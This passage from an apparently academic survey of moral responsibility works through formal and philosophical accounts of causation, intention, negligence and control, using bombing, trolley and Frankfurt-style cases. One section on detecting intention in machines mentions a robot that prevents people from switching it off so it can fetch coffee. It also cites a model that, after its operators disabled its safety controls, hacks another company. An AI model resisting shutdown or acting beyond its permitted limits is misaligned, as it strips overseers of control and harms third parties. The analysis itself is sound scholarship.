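Neither the agent's own probabilities nor the improved ones represent moral ignorance, because the wrongness of slavery isn't one of the variables in a causal model. The Sumerian lord knows that a captive will be confined if he buys her and free if he lets her go, so δ for her confinement is 1, whatever he thinks about slavery. Arpaly and Harman would welcome this result, but the formula gives the same δ to a person who confines someone reluctantly and with great concern for them.

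### The bomb with two switches

So far we have compared how likely an outcome is under each action. Braham and van Hees instead compare how likely the agent is to cause it. In Beckers's translation of their theory into causal models, an agent meets the epistemic condition if some alternative action would have made them less likely to cause the outcome. The condition he draws from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner requires only that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, whoever caused it.

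The two conditions usually agree, because the surest way to make something happen is often to cause it. Beckers devised a case in which they don't. Two switches, S₁ and S₂, connect three detonators to a bomb. The variables are 1 if a switch is on, a detonator works or the bomb (B) explodes:

D₁ = S₁ and not S₂

D₂ = S₂ and not S₁

D₃ = S₁

B = D₁ or D₂ or D₃

One assassin controls S₁ and a second controls S₂. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on S₁. The second turns on S₂, which guarantees an explosion. The first leaves S₁ off, and the bomb explodes through D₂.

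| S₁ | S₂ | Does the bomb explode? | Does the second assassin's choice cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0.4) | On | Yes, through D₂ | Yes |
| On (0.6) | On | Yes, through D₃ | No |
| Off (0.4) | Off | No | No |
| On (0.6) | Off | Yes, through D₁ and D₃ | Yes |

In the last row, surprisingly, leaving S₂ off counts as a cause of the explosion because it lets D₁ work, even though D₃ would have set off the bomb anyway. Beckers shows that NESS, Halpern and Pearl's definition and CNESS all give this result.

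Turning on S₂ therefore raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the second assassin's chance of causing one from 0.6 to 0.4. On Braham and van Hees's condition he isn't responsible for the explosion, because he chose the action that was less likely to cause it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition he can be, because he made the explosion more likely. He obviously is responsible, so Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should take priority over the probability of causing it.

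The example counts against Braham and van Hees only if the model includes the detonators. Without them, the four equations reduce to B = S₁ or S₂, the same form as the equation for two bullets that strike together. Turning on S₂ is then certain to cause the explosion, leaving it off never does, and Braham and van Hees's condition gives the right answer. They would describe the case this way, since their own models have no intermediate steps. But we need such steps for cases like the bullet that arrives too late, and once we include them, Beckers is right that we can't rely only on the agent's chance of causing the outcome.

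### The firing squad

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition fails in a different case. Ten highly trained soldiers form a firing squad, and each is certain that the others will shoot. Each therefore believes that the prisoner will die whether or not he fires. No alternative would have made the death less likely, so no soldier meets the condition and, by that standard, nobody is responsible for the death. Beckers finds this unacceptable, and notes that Fischer and Ravizza reached the same conclusion about an agent who chooses to cause an outcome he knows is inevitable.

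Braham and van Hees's condition gives the right answer here. A soldier who shoots is likely to be a cause of the death, and one who holds fire isn't. Beckers therefore combines the two conditions in his Definition 10. An agent who performs an action a is responsible for an outcome if a is a CNESS cause of the outcome and there is some alternative a′ such that either:

1. the agent believed that the outcome was more likely with a than with a′; or
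2. the agent believed that the outcome was equally likely with both, but that a was more likely to cause it than a′.

| Epistemic condition | Second assassin with the bomb | Soldier in the firing squad |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees, with the detonators in the model | Not met | Met |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Met | Not met |
| Beckers | Met, by clause 1 | Met, by clause 2 |

Definition 10 improves on both, but clause 2 applies only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose a soldier believes that the prisoner has a 0.99 chance of dying if he shoots, and is certain to die if he refuses, because a better marksman will take his place. The soldier shoots and kills the prisoner. Shooting made the death slightly less likely, so neither clause applies, and he isn't responsible under this definition. He would have been responsible if he had thought his own shot was also certain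 to kill. A difference of 0.01 might matter a little to how much we blame him, but it shouldn't decide whether he is responsible at all, since the prisoner's family could sensibly ask him why he fired in either case.

Clause 1 has the opposite fault, because any increase in probability satisfies it. Beckers introduces the epistemic condition with a train driver who hits a car crossing the line illegally. He says the driver isn't responsible for the resulting death because the driver could not have known it would happen. But every train driver knows that driving a train makes a fatal collision slightly more likely than staying at home. If staying at home is one of the alternatives, this driver meets clause 1, and since driving the train also caused the death, Definition 10 makes him responsible for it.

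Beckers could answer that the driver's degree of responsibility, which he defines separately, would be tiny. But his original judgment was that the driver had no responsibility at all. Comparing what the driver did only with precautions the driver ought to have taken, such as sounding the horn or keeping to the speed limit, would fit that judgment better. A driver who took all of them would then not be responsible for the death, however well he understood that trains sometimes hit cars.

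## What does intention add?

Suppose two plane owners each put a bomb on their own plane, knowing that it will kill everyone on board. One wants the insurance money. The other wants to kill a business rival who is among the passengers. Each could have left the bomb at home with no effort or expense, and everyone would have lived, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for every death. But only the second owner aimed to kill anyone. The first would have been just as happy if all the passengers had parachuted to safety, as long as the insurer paid.

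The owners would also behave differently if the rival missed the flight. The second would look for another way to kill him, while the first wouldn't care who was on board. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sets out an influential view of intention that explains this difference. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed it, and the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned it into a formal theory in which intention is "choice with commitment". People who intend something look for ways to achieve it, reject plans that conflict with it and keep track of whether they are succeeding. They need not intend all the side effects they expect.

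### When does an agent intend an outcome?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish between intending an action and intending its outcome. An agent intends an action if they perform it, could have done something else, and expected nothing else to be better. In an example they take from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man called Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to run anyone over. He didn't know who the pedestrian was and would have preferred to miss him.

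For outcomes, the basic idea is that an agent intends to affect something if they would have had no reason to act had it been going to turn out that way regardless. To test this for an action a, we take the following steps:

1. Calculate the expected utility of a.
2. Choose a set of outcome variables and fix them at the values they would have after a.
3. With those values fixed, calculate the expected utility of each alternative.
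4. If some alternative is now at least as good as a, check whether any smaller part of the set would have been enough. If not, the agent intended to affect every variable in the set.

Intending to affect a variable is different from intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that an intended outcome be the one the agent considers best among those they thought the action might lead to.

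This last condition allows agents to intend outcomes they don't believe they can influence, as Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose a drug eases a severe illness in half of all patients, while the other half recover completely with or without it. A doctor who prescribes the drug intends to affect her patient's health, and a complete recovery is the best result she considers possible. She therefore counts as intending a complete recovery, although she knows the drug can't bring one about. Ward and colleagues solve this problem by also specifying the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. On their definition, the doctor intends to ease the illness if her patient wouldn't recover anyway, and she doesn't intend a complete recovery.

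### Rufus and Sibella

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a story about another Louis to explain why we need sets of outcomes. He plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and Sibella's is worth nothing. Going to jail would be worth -200 to him, but suppose he is sure he will get away with it, so planting the bomb is worth 100.

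If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis could get the same 100 by doing nothing, so he intends Rufus's death. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and Louis would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't intend her death.

In a second version, Louis wants them both dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. He would still have planted the bomb if it had made no difference to Rufus, because he would still have gained 50 from Sibella's death. The same is true the other way round. If we considered only one death at a time, we would have to conclude that he intended neither.

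| Deaths that would happen anyway | Value of doing nothing, first version | Value of doing nothing, second version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Planting the bomb is worth 100 in both versions. In the first, doing nothing is equally good if Rufus's death is fixed, whether or not Sibella's is too. Intention requires the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true, so Louis intends only Rufus's death. In the second, doing nothing is equally good only if both deaths are fixed, so he intends both. Louis's degree of blameworthiness for Sibella's death is 1 in both versions, although he intends it only in the second.

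The result can also depend on the set of alternatives we consider, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. Suppose someone can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and he subtracts 1 for the time and trouble of any rescue. Saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he saves George.

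If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, the man intends to save George but doesn't intend to keep his shoes clean. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends both, because he would have saved the two of them if that wouldn't have dirtied his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including what society regards as the moral choice among the alternatives. This tells us more about the man, but we then need a moral judgment before we can say what he intended.

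### The trolley on a loop

As we saw with Anna, someone who diverts the trolley in the ordinary case doesn't intend the death on the side track. Judith Jarvis Thomson described a variant in which the side track loops back and rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people. The diverted trolley will still kill them unless it hits the man on the loop, whose body will stop it.

We can model this with three variables. H is 1 if the trolley hits the man, D is 1 if he dies, and S is 1 if the trolley stops before it reaches the five. The equations are H = A, D = H and S = H. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the effort of pulling the lever counts as −0.1, so pulling it is worth −1.1.

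If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth −1, which is slightly better than pulling it. The agent therefore intends to hit him. If he were going to die anyway, but from something other than the trolley, leaving the lever alone would lead to six deaths and be worth −6. The agent would still pull the lever, so they don't intend to kill him.

Now suppose we leave out H and write D = A and S = D, so that the man's death stops the trolley. If we hold his death fixed, the trolley stops whether or not the agent pulls the lever. Leaving the lever alone is worth −1 again, so in this model the agent does intend to kill him.

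The agent and the tracks are the same in both models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. But this makes it too easy to avoid intending a death. A murderer who can imagine his victim surviving could say that he only intended the bullet to enter the victim's heart. Anyone who uses a man's body to stop a trolley treats him the same way whether or not they can imagine him surviving, so it shouldn't matter much morally whether they intended the death or only the collision.

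The choice of variables can also hide what an agent ultimately wants. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each, and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If we fix the grades, the job follows, and not studying is worth 20. If we fix only the job, not studying is worth 10. So she counts as intending to get good grades but not to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the right answer by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assigning the 10 units to that feeling instead of the grades. Now we must fix both the feeling and the job to make not studying worth more than studying, so she intends both.

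### How do people work out what someone intended?

We usually have to infer people's intentions from what they do. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) combines an earlier version of the definition with a model of how observers make these inferences. The observer starts with an idea of what people generally want and revises it after seeing what someone does.

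As a simplified example, suppose one person in ten wants to kill as many people as possible, everyone else wants to save as many as possible, and each person does the opposite of what they want 5% of the time. If we see someone divert a trolley from one person towards two, the probability that they wanted to kill is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. If they divert it from five people towards one, the probability is less than 1%.

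To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about a man called Hank who throws a switch. They used 11 versions with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether it was permissible to throw the switch, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track.

In every version, people were more likely to think that Hank acted to save than to kill. They were most likely to think he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. They were more lenient towards someone who saved his brother, even when he killed two strangers to do so.

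The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, or 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five. Its permissibility predictions weighted the inferred intention to harm at 0.8 and the difference between lives saved and lives lost at 0.2. The fit is impressive, but all 11 versions used an ordinary side track, where hitting the person there does nothing to help anyone else, so the experiment shows how people detect a bad motive, not whether they object to using someone as a means. On that question, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier work by John Mikhail, who found that people consider throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case.

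### Can a bad intention make an act wrong?

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional explanation of why turning the trolley might be worse in the loop case. It permits an act with good and bad effects if the good outweighs the bad and the agent intends the good effects but doesn't intend the bad ones as either an end or a means. Hitting the man is a side effect in the ordinary trolley case, but in the loop case it is the means of saving the five.

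T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that the doctrine of double effect confuses the question of whether an act is permissible with the question of what it reveals about the person who did it. Someone deciding what to do needs to answer the first question. Scanlon holds that intentions matter for the second question but seldom for the first.

Suppose a pilot in a just war asks whether he may bomb a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. We would want to know how important the factory is, how many civilians are at risk and whether he could attack at night. It would be odd to tell him that the answer depends on whether he aims to destroy the factory or to terrorise the civilians. If the raid is permissible, a pilot who hates the civilians may fly it too, although his hatred is a serious fault.

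One possible reply uses a third trolley case, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised but didn't test on participants. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch further along can send the trolley onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch seems permissible only if you also intend to throw the second. So in this case, whether an act is permissible does seem to depend on an intention.

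Scanlon can answer that the intention matters only because it helps predict what will happen. If a reliable colleague were standing at the second switch, you could throw the first one without intending to do anything else. This seems right, so the case doesn't refute him.

A better reply comes from financial law. Traders commit an offence called spoofing when they place orders that they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand. The same order would be legal if the trader meant to honour it. The intention is part of what makes the act deceptive, and we can't replace it with a prediction that the order will be cancelled, because the trader would still be trying to deceive people if a computer fault stopped him from cancelling. Scanlon allows for some exceptions of this kind, such as pretending to act out of friendship, but they are fairly special cases, and his view is convincing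 for most harmful acts.

If Scanlon is right, intention matters mainly for assessing blame. It makes some difference there. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. We blame the first person more if they meant to hit the other than if they were eager to answer a question. But having no bad intention is often a poor defence. The plane owner who wanted the insurance money showed hardly more regard for the passengers than the owner who wanted to kill one of them.

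### Side effects and the criminal law

Criminal courts have had to deal with people like the first plane owner. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a case from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The insurance is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth a negative amount k, so planting the bomb is worth 100 + k. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, going shopping would be worth 101 and the owner would do that instead, so the owner intends to get the money. If the passengers were going to die anyway, going shopping would be worth only 1 + k and the owner would still plant the bomb, so the owner doesn't intend their deaths. The result is the same whether the owner barely minds the deaths (k = −1) or is horrified by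 them (k = −90).

English law can still treat the owner as intending the passengers' deaths. Since *R v Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result and the defendant realised this. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton adds it to the formal theory by setting a probability threshold. An agent who intends one result also obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect is likely enough given the action, or given that the intended result occurs. The second option covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds.

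This definition ignores why the agent accepted the side effect. Anyone who diverts the ordinary trolley is certain that the man will die, and so obliquely intends his death just as the plane owner does. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injuries but the fire would be fatal. We surely don't want to treat him like the plane owner. Oblique intent must therefore be combined with an account of when harm is justified.

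Ashton's definition of direct intent has a different problem, which is that it is much too broad. It requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that the action could cause it and aimed at it. But an agent also counts as aiming at a result if some alternative was less likely to cause it. Ashton's definition includes this condition because courts can't observe people's aims and so infer them from conduct. If someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, we can safely conclude that the shooter meant to harm the other person. As a definition, however, the condition would also make the passengers' deaths directly intended, because the plane owner could have gone shopping, which was less likely to kill them. The condition is close to requiring that δ be above 0, and we would lose the distinction between aims and side effects.

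### Recklessness and negligence

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, ranks four states of mind from most to least culpable. The table applies them to a death.

| State of mind | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the death is the agent's conscious object | A sniper who shoots at a distant target |
| Knowledge | The agent is aware that the death is practically certain | The plane owner who wants the insurance money |
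| Recklessness | The agent consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | A driver who knows he is too drunk to drive safely |
| Negligence | The agent is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | A doctor who is sure a drug is safe because he hasn't read the warnings |

We can express much of this with the tools we already have. For purpose, we need the agent's utilities. For knowledge, the agent's own probability of the death must be close to 1. For recklessness, δ must be substantial when calculated from the agent's own probabilities. For negligence, δ must be substantial when calculated from the probabilities the agent should have had, but it may be 0 on the agent's own, as with the doctor in the earlier example, whose figures were 0.19 and 0.

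Intention makes the greatest difference when the probability of harm is low. Suppose the sniper has a 1% chance of hitting his distant target, and a motorist's slightly careless overtaking has a 1% chance of killing someone. Each has a δ of 0.01 for a death. If both kill someone, the sniper is a murderer, and the motorist is at most reckless. Ashton notes that if intention didn't count, people could attempt long shots with impunity. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that with such odds we would often say an agent "hopes" for an outcome rather than intends it, but hoping to kill someone doesn't excuse shooting at them.

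Whether a risk is reckless also depends on how severe the harm would be, which the degree of blameworthiness does not take into account. As Ashton points out, repetition matters too, especially for software. A system that takes a 0.1% risk of an accident on each of 1,000 independent occasions has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

The legal ranking is only a rough guide to moral blame. A man who hits a child while racing past a school for fun is merely reckless, but he may deserve more blame than a man who purposely kills his dying wife because she begs him to.

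### Can we detect intention in a machine?

Some researchers think we can apply these definitions to artificial agents without deciding whether such agents have minds. Ward and colleagues propose changing an agent's environment so that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checking whether its behaviour changes. If a robot normally prevents people from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee, but stops doing so when nobody can switch it off, it was intentionally avoiding shutdown to get the coffee. The test matches their definition of intention in terms of beliefs and utilities only if the agent adapts optimally to such changes. A badly trained robot might keep guarding its switch out of something like habit, and we would wrongly conclude that staying on wasn't its aim.

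*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers systems that learn which actions earn rewards without learning how those actions work. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, by which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require a plan, and we can perhaps say that a system "wants" what its training rewards. But it is doubtful whether a system with no model of the world believes anything about the results of its actions, as the paper acknowledges.

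In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) uses two numbers to investigate accidents. Agency is the highest probability the system could have given the accident minus the lowest. The intention quotient is where the system's actual behaviour falls in that range. If a car could have made the probability of a collision anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and its behaviour made it 0.7, its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. High values of both are evidence that the car intended the collision. But someone who diverts the trolley in the ordinary trolley case gets the maximum value of both for the man's death, which they don't intend. The two numbers are therefore closer to a measure of blameworthiness than of what an agent is aiming at.

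Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, ask how far a system behaves like an intentional agent in general. They propose scoring its purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence from 0 to 4 each, and using the average to decide how much supervision it needs. They give a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant a score of about 3, and they stress that nobody has validated the test. Averaging also hides important differences. A system that scores 4, 0, 4, 4 and 3 averages 3.0, the same as one that scores 3 on everything, although the first has no foresight and so couldn't knowingly cause harm.

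Other recent work looks for intention in the people who develop and operate AI systems. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a system's goals as evidence of its developer's state of mind. If a company tells a system to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences, and the system promotes addictive content, this suggests that the company was reckless or negligent, not that it had a specific intention to cause addiction. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of operators who disable a model's safety controls and tell it only to score well on a security benchmark. The model then hacks another company. On the formal definitions, the hacking would be an intended means if the model did it to get a better score. The operators may not have intended the hacking, but the paper argues that they can still be liable if harm of this general kind was a foreseeable result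 of their choices.

How much an ordinary user can foresee is less clear. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, which makes it hard to show that the user was negligent about any one of them. Negligence will become easier to show as people learn what such agents tend to do. A user who ignores well-known dangers and falls far below the usual standards of care may then be reckless.

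## What control over the act is needed?

A person is not responsible for an act she had no control over, even if it causes a death. Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, recalls the case of Ken Parks, who in 1987 drove to his mother-in-law's home in his sleep and stabbed her. A court acquitted him of murder on the ground that a sleepwalker is unaware of what he does and has no control over it. Under the control condition, an agent is responsible for an act only if she has the right kind of power over it. Many philosophers accept some version of this condition, but they disagree about which power matters.

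### Could the agent have done otherwise?

The traditional answer is the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) turn this principle into a formal definition. A coalition, meaning any group of agents or a single person, is blamable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it.

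Their example is a real case from California, in which police arrested a man after a four-year-old boy accidentally shot the man's two-year-old granddaughter with a gun he had not locked away. The man could either hide the gun or leave it exposed. A play is a combination of what the agents do and what results, and three plays are possible: (hide, alive), (expose, alive) and (expose, dead). A coalition C is blamable for an outcome φ on a play if:

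1. φ is true on that play; and
2. the members of C had actions available such that φ is false on every play in which they perform those actions.

The man is blamable for the girl's death because she died and would have lived on every play in which he hid the gun. If he had left the gun out and nothing had happened, he would not be blamable for a death, but his degree of blameworthiness would be the same.

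The word "every" makes the definition very strict. If a locked safe fails once in a million times, (hide, dead) is also a possible play. The man then had no strategy that was certain to prevent the death, so he isn't blamable even if he left the gun on the kitchen table. If the safe is perfect, but he puts the gun on a high shelf and the boy climbs up to get it, he is exactly as blamable as if he had left it on the table. The degree of blameworthiness handles both cases better, because it depends on how much each precaution would have reduced the risk.

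The definition also has no knowledge condition, so under it the King is blamable for the death of a plant he has never heard of. If we add the four-year-old to the game as an agent who could have left the trigger alone, he is blamable too. Naumov and Tao avoid this result by treating the man as the only agent.

The meaning of "could have" is also unclear. Philosophers such as A. J. Ayer and G. E. Moore proposed that people could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they chosen to. This may be true of us even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do. The usual objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that a man with an overwhelming compulsion to wash his hands would stop if he chose to, but he can't choose to.

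Formal models have the same weakness. We can use one to calculate what would happen if the man stopped washing, but not whether he was able to stop, because whoever builds the model has to decide that before putting "stop washing" on the list of actions.

### Jones and Black

Harry Frankfurt published his well-known example in 1969 to show that the principle of alternative possibilities is false. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will give him a loaded gun and get him to shoot Smith instead. Black can tell exactly what Jones does, and he is certain to succeed if he intervenes. Jones poisons the drink for his own reasons, Smith dies, and Black never intervenes.

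Jones could not have prevented Smith's death, but he seems fully responsible for it. Let P be 1 if Jones uses the poison, B if Black intervenes, S if Jones shoots and D if Smith dies:

B = not P

S = B

D = P or S

Black has the same role as Billy, who would have thrown his rock if Suzy hadn't. The poisoning is therefore an actual cause of Smith's death under Halpern and Pearl's definition, and Beckers points out that it is also an actual cause under NESS and CNESS.

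Under Naumov and Tao's definition, Jones isn't blamable for Smith's death, because he had no strategy to prevent it. If we treat Black as a second agent who could have stayed at home, he isn't blamable either, since he couldn't have stopped Jones from using the poison. Together they could have kept Smith alive, so only the pair is blamable.

Jones's degree of blameworthiness depends on what he believed. Suppose the poison is certain to kill, refusing to use it has no extra cost, and Jones thinks there is a probability q that Black would bring about Smith's death anyway. Then δ and Jones's degree of blameworthiness are both 1 − q.

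| What Jones believes about Black | q | Degree of blameworthiness | Responsible under Definition 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has never heard of him | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Black would probably succeed | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Black would certainly succeed | 1 | 0 | Yes |

In many versions of the story, Jones doesn't know that Black is there, and the measure then gives the answer most people expect. The last case is controversial: Jones has a degree of 0 although he caused and intended the death. Under Beckers's Definition 10 he is still responsible, because he knew that using the poison would cause the death and that declining to use it would not.

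Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think 0 is a reasonable result. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate when the army would install that candidate anyway. If the army were certain to succeed, the voter's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome would be 0. They add that nobody could be certain of this, so in practice the degree would be above 0.

The appeal to uncertainty doesn't help much. If q is 0.99, Jones's degree is 0.01, which is still far too low for a man who poisoned someone on purpose. The voter is a more persuasive example, but perhaps only because one vote rarely decides an election and there is usually nothing wrong with casting it.

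Suppose instead that a single official decides whether to execute a dissident. He signs the order out of spite, certain that the army would otherwise shoot the dissident the same night. Like the soldiers in the firing squad, he is responsible for the death even though he couldn't have prevented it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could answer that Jones has a degree of 1 for a more specific outcome, Smith's death by poison, since Smith would otherwise have died of a gunshot. This works in their version of the story. But in the usual version, Black would interfere with Jones's deliberation to make him perform the same act. The only outcome that then depends on Jones is that he poisoned Smith without Black's interference. If we blame him for that, we are judging how the killing came about rather than whether he could have avoided it.

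### Does Frankfurt's example work?

David Widerker and Carl Ginet object that Black can't know in advance what Jones will do unless something already determines it. If something does, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If nothing does, then Jones may still be able to do otherwise. Other philosophers have designed more elaborate versions of the example to avoid this dilemma.

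Frankfurt later said he had mainly wanted to draw attention to the difference between making an action unavoidable and bringing it about. Black made the poisoning unavoidable but contributed nothing to it.

The dilemma shows that the example is unlikely to convert someone who already believes that determinism rules out responsibility. But the dilemma concerns acts that people can't avoid, and the official could easily have refused to sign, even though he couldn't have kept the dissident alive. So we don't need an infallible observer like Black to see that people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't have prevented. The claim that they can also be responsible for acts they couldn't have avoided is more controversial, although Frankfurt's distinction makes it plausible.

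### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza developed Frankfurt's idea into a theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that responsibility requires guidance control, which people have when they act from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation.

They focus on the mechanism because Black would have made sure that Jones killed Smith whatever reasons there were against it, so Jones himself doesn't seem responsive to reasons. But Black's interference would have been a different mechanism from the one that actually led to the poisoning. To test for guidance control, we keep the actual mechanism and change the reasons. If Jones had been deliberating in his usual way and had noticed a policeman at the next table, he might well have poured the drink away.

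A mechanism doesn't have to respond to every good reason, or else nobody who acted badly would be responsible for doing so. Fischer and Ravizza require it to respond to reasons in an understandable pattern. For example, if Jones would have spared Smith for $1,000, he should also have been willing to spare him for $2,000. Some of the reasons must be moral.

This explains the verdict on Ken Parks. In his sleep, he presumably responded to bends in the road on the way to his mother-in-law's house, but he couldn't respond to what he was doing to her. Someone under hypnosis or in the grip of an irresistible urge also lacks guidance control, because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were not to.

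Some critics question the distinction Fischer and Ravizza draw between recognising reasons and acting on them. Others object to the focus on mechanisms. The result of the test can depend on how we describe the mechanism. Described as "deliberation", it responds to many reasons, but described as "deliberation by a man consumed by hatred of Smith", it may respond to hardly any. Several philosophers, including Michael McKenna and Carolina Sartorio, therefore attribute responsiveness to the agent instead. They have to explain why Jones remains responsive when Black is watching him.

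### What if someone else chose your values?

Alfred Mele's example of Ann and Beth shows why responding to reasons may not be enough. Ann acquired her values in the normal way. A team of neuroscientists secretly gives Beth the same values, and she endorses them on reflection. Ann and Beth now deliberate in the same way and respond to the same reasons, but Mele thinks only Ann governs herself.

Fischer and Ravizza can say that Beth's mechanism isn't her own. On their view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which depends on their history as well as what they are like now. But if taking responsibility partly consists in seeing oneself a certain way, the neuroscientists could presumably implant that self-image too. Fischer and Ravizza would then have to explain which ways of coming to see oneself as responsible are genuine.

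McKenna has suggested the tougher reply that Beth may be as responsible as Ann, since none of us has full control over how we acquired our values. This is hard to accept the morning after the operation, but it becomes easier with time. If Beth lives with her new values for ten years, has plenty of chances to question them and keeps them, it is no longer clear why they are less her own than Ann's are. Perhaps she at first lacked an opportunity to revise her values, rather than a particular kind of past.

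Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for the opposite conclusion, that Ann is no more responsible than Beth. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White after the same process of reasoning:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and steer his reasoning directly with a radio-like device.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum to reason in this way.
3. Plum's upbringing and culture determined his character.
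4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

In every case, Plum meets the usual conditions for responsibility set by compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Pereboom thinks Plum obviously isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. If Pereboom is right, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

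Some critics reply that something other than determinism explains why Plum is not responsible in Case 1. McKenna argues in the other direction, from Plum's responsibility in Case 4 to his responsibility in the other cases.

The judgment about Case 1 seems the weakest part of the argument. We are tempted to excuse Plum because we imagine he couldn't change his mind unless the neuroscientists let him. But if his reasoning responds to reasons as well as an ordinary person's, it is much less obvious that we should excuse him. Case 2 is harder for compatibilists, since we can imagine that the neuroscientists left Plum alone after programming him. Compatibilists have to accept that he is responsible or add a condition about his history.

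### Responsibility without desert

The four cases are only about determinism, but Pereboom argues separately that we would lack the necessary freedom even if determinism were false. He concludes that nobody ever deserves blame in the basic sense, which means deserving it simply for having done wrong, whether or not blaming them would do any good.

Galen Strawson reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He argues that we choose what we do because of what seems worth choosing. To be ultimately responsible for a choice, we would therefore have to be responsible for what seemed worth choosing, which would require an earlier choice, and so on. Only someone who had created himself could end the series, and nobody can create himself. The argument resembles the regress about ignorance, but it also applies to people who knowingly do wrong.

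Robert Kane replies that the series ends with undetermined choices that shape our characters, such as those we make when torn between two ideas of what to become. We have our own reasons for whichever option we choose. But if nothing about us settles which one we choose, it's hard to see why the choice is more up to us than a determined one would be. A better reply is that Strawson asks for too much. We can be responsible for our characters to some extent if we can change them, even if we didn't create them from nothing.

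Pereboom thinks many of our responses to wrongdoing can still be justified for forward-looking reasons: to protect potential victims, repair relationships and help people improve. If a man steals from his sister, she can still ask him to explain himself, pay her back and stop stealing, even if he doesn't deserve to suffer for it.

Older forward-looking theories faced the objection that it might sometimes be useful to blame an innocent person. This is less of a problem for Pereboom's aims of reconciliation and moral improvement, since there would be no point in asking the wrong brother to make amends. It is more of a problem for his aim of protecting people, because convicting an innocent person might deter other criminals.

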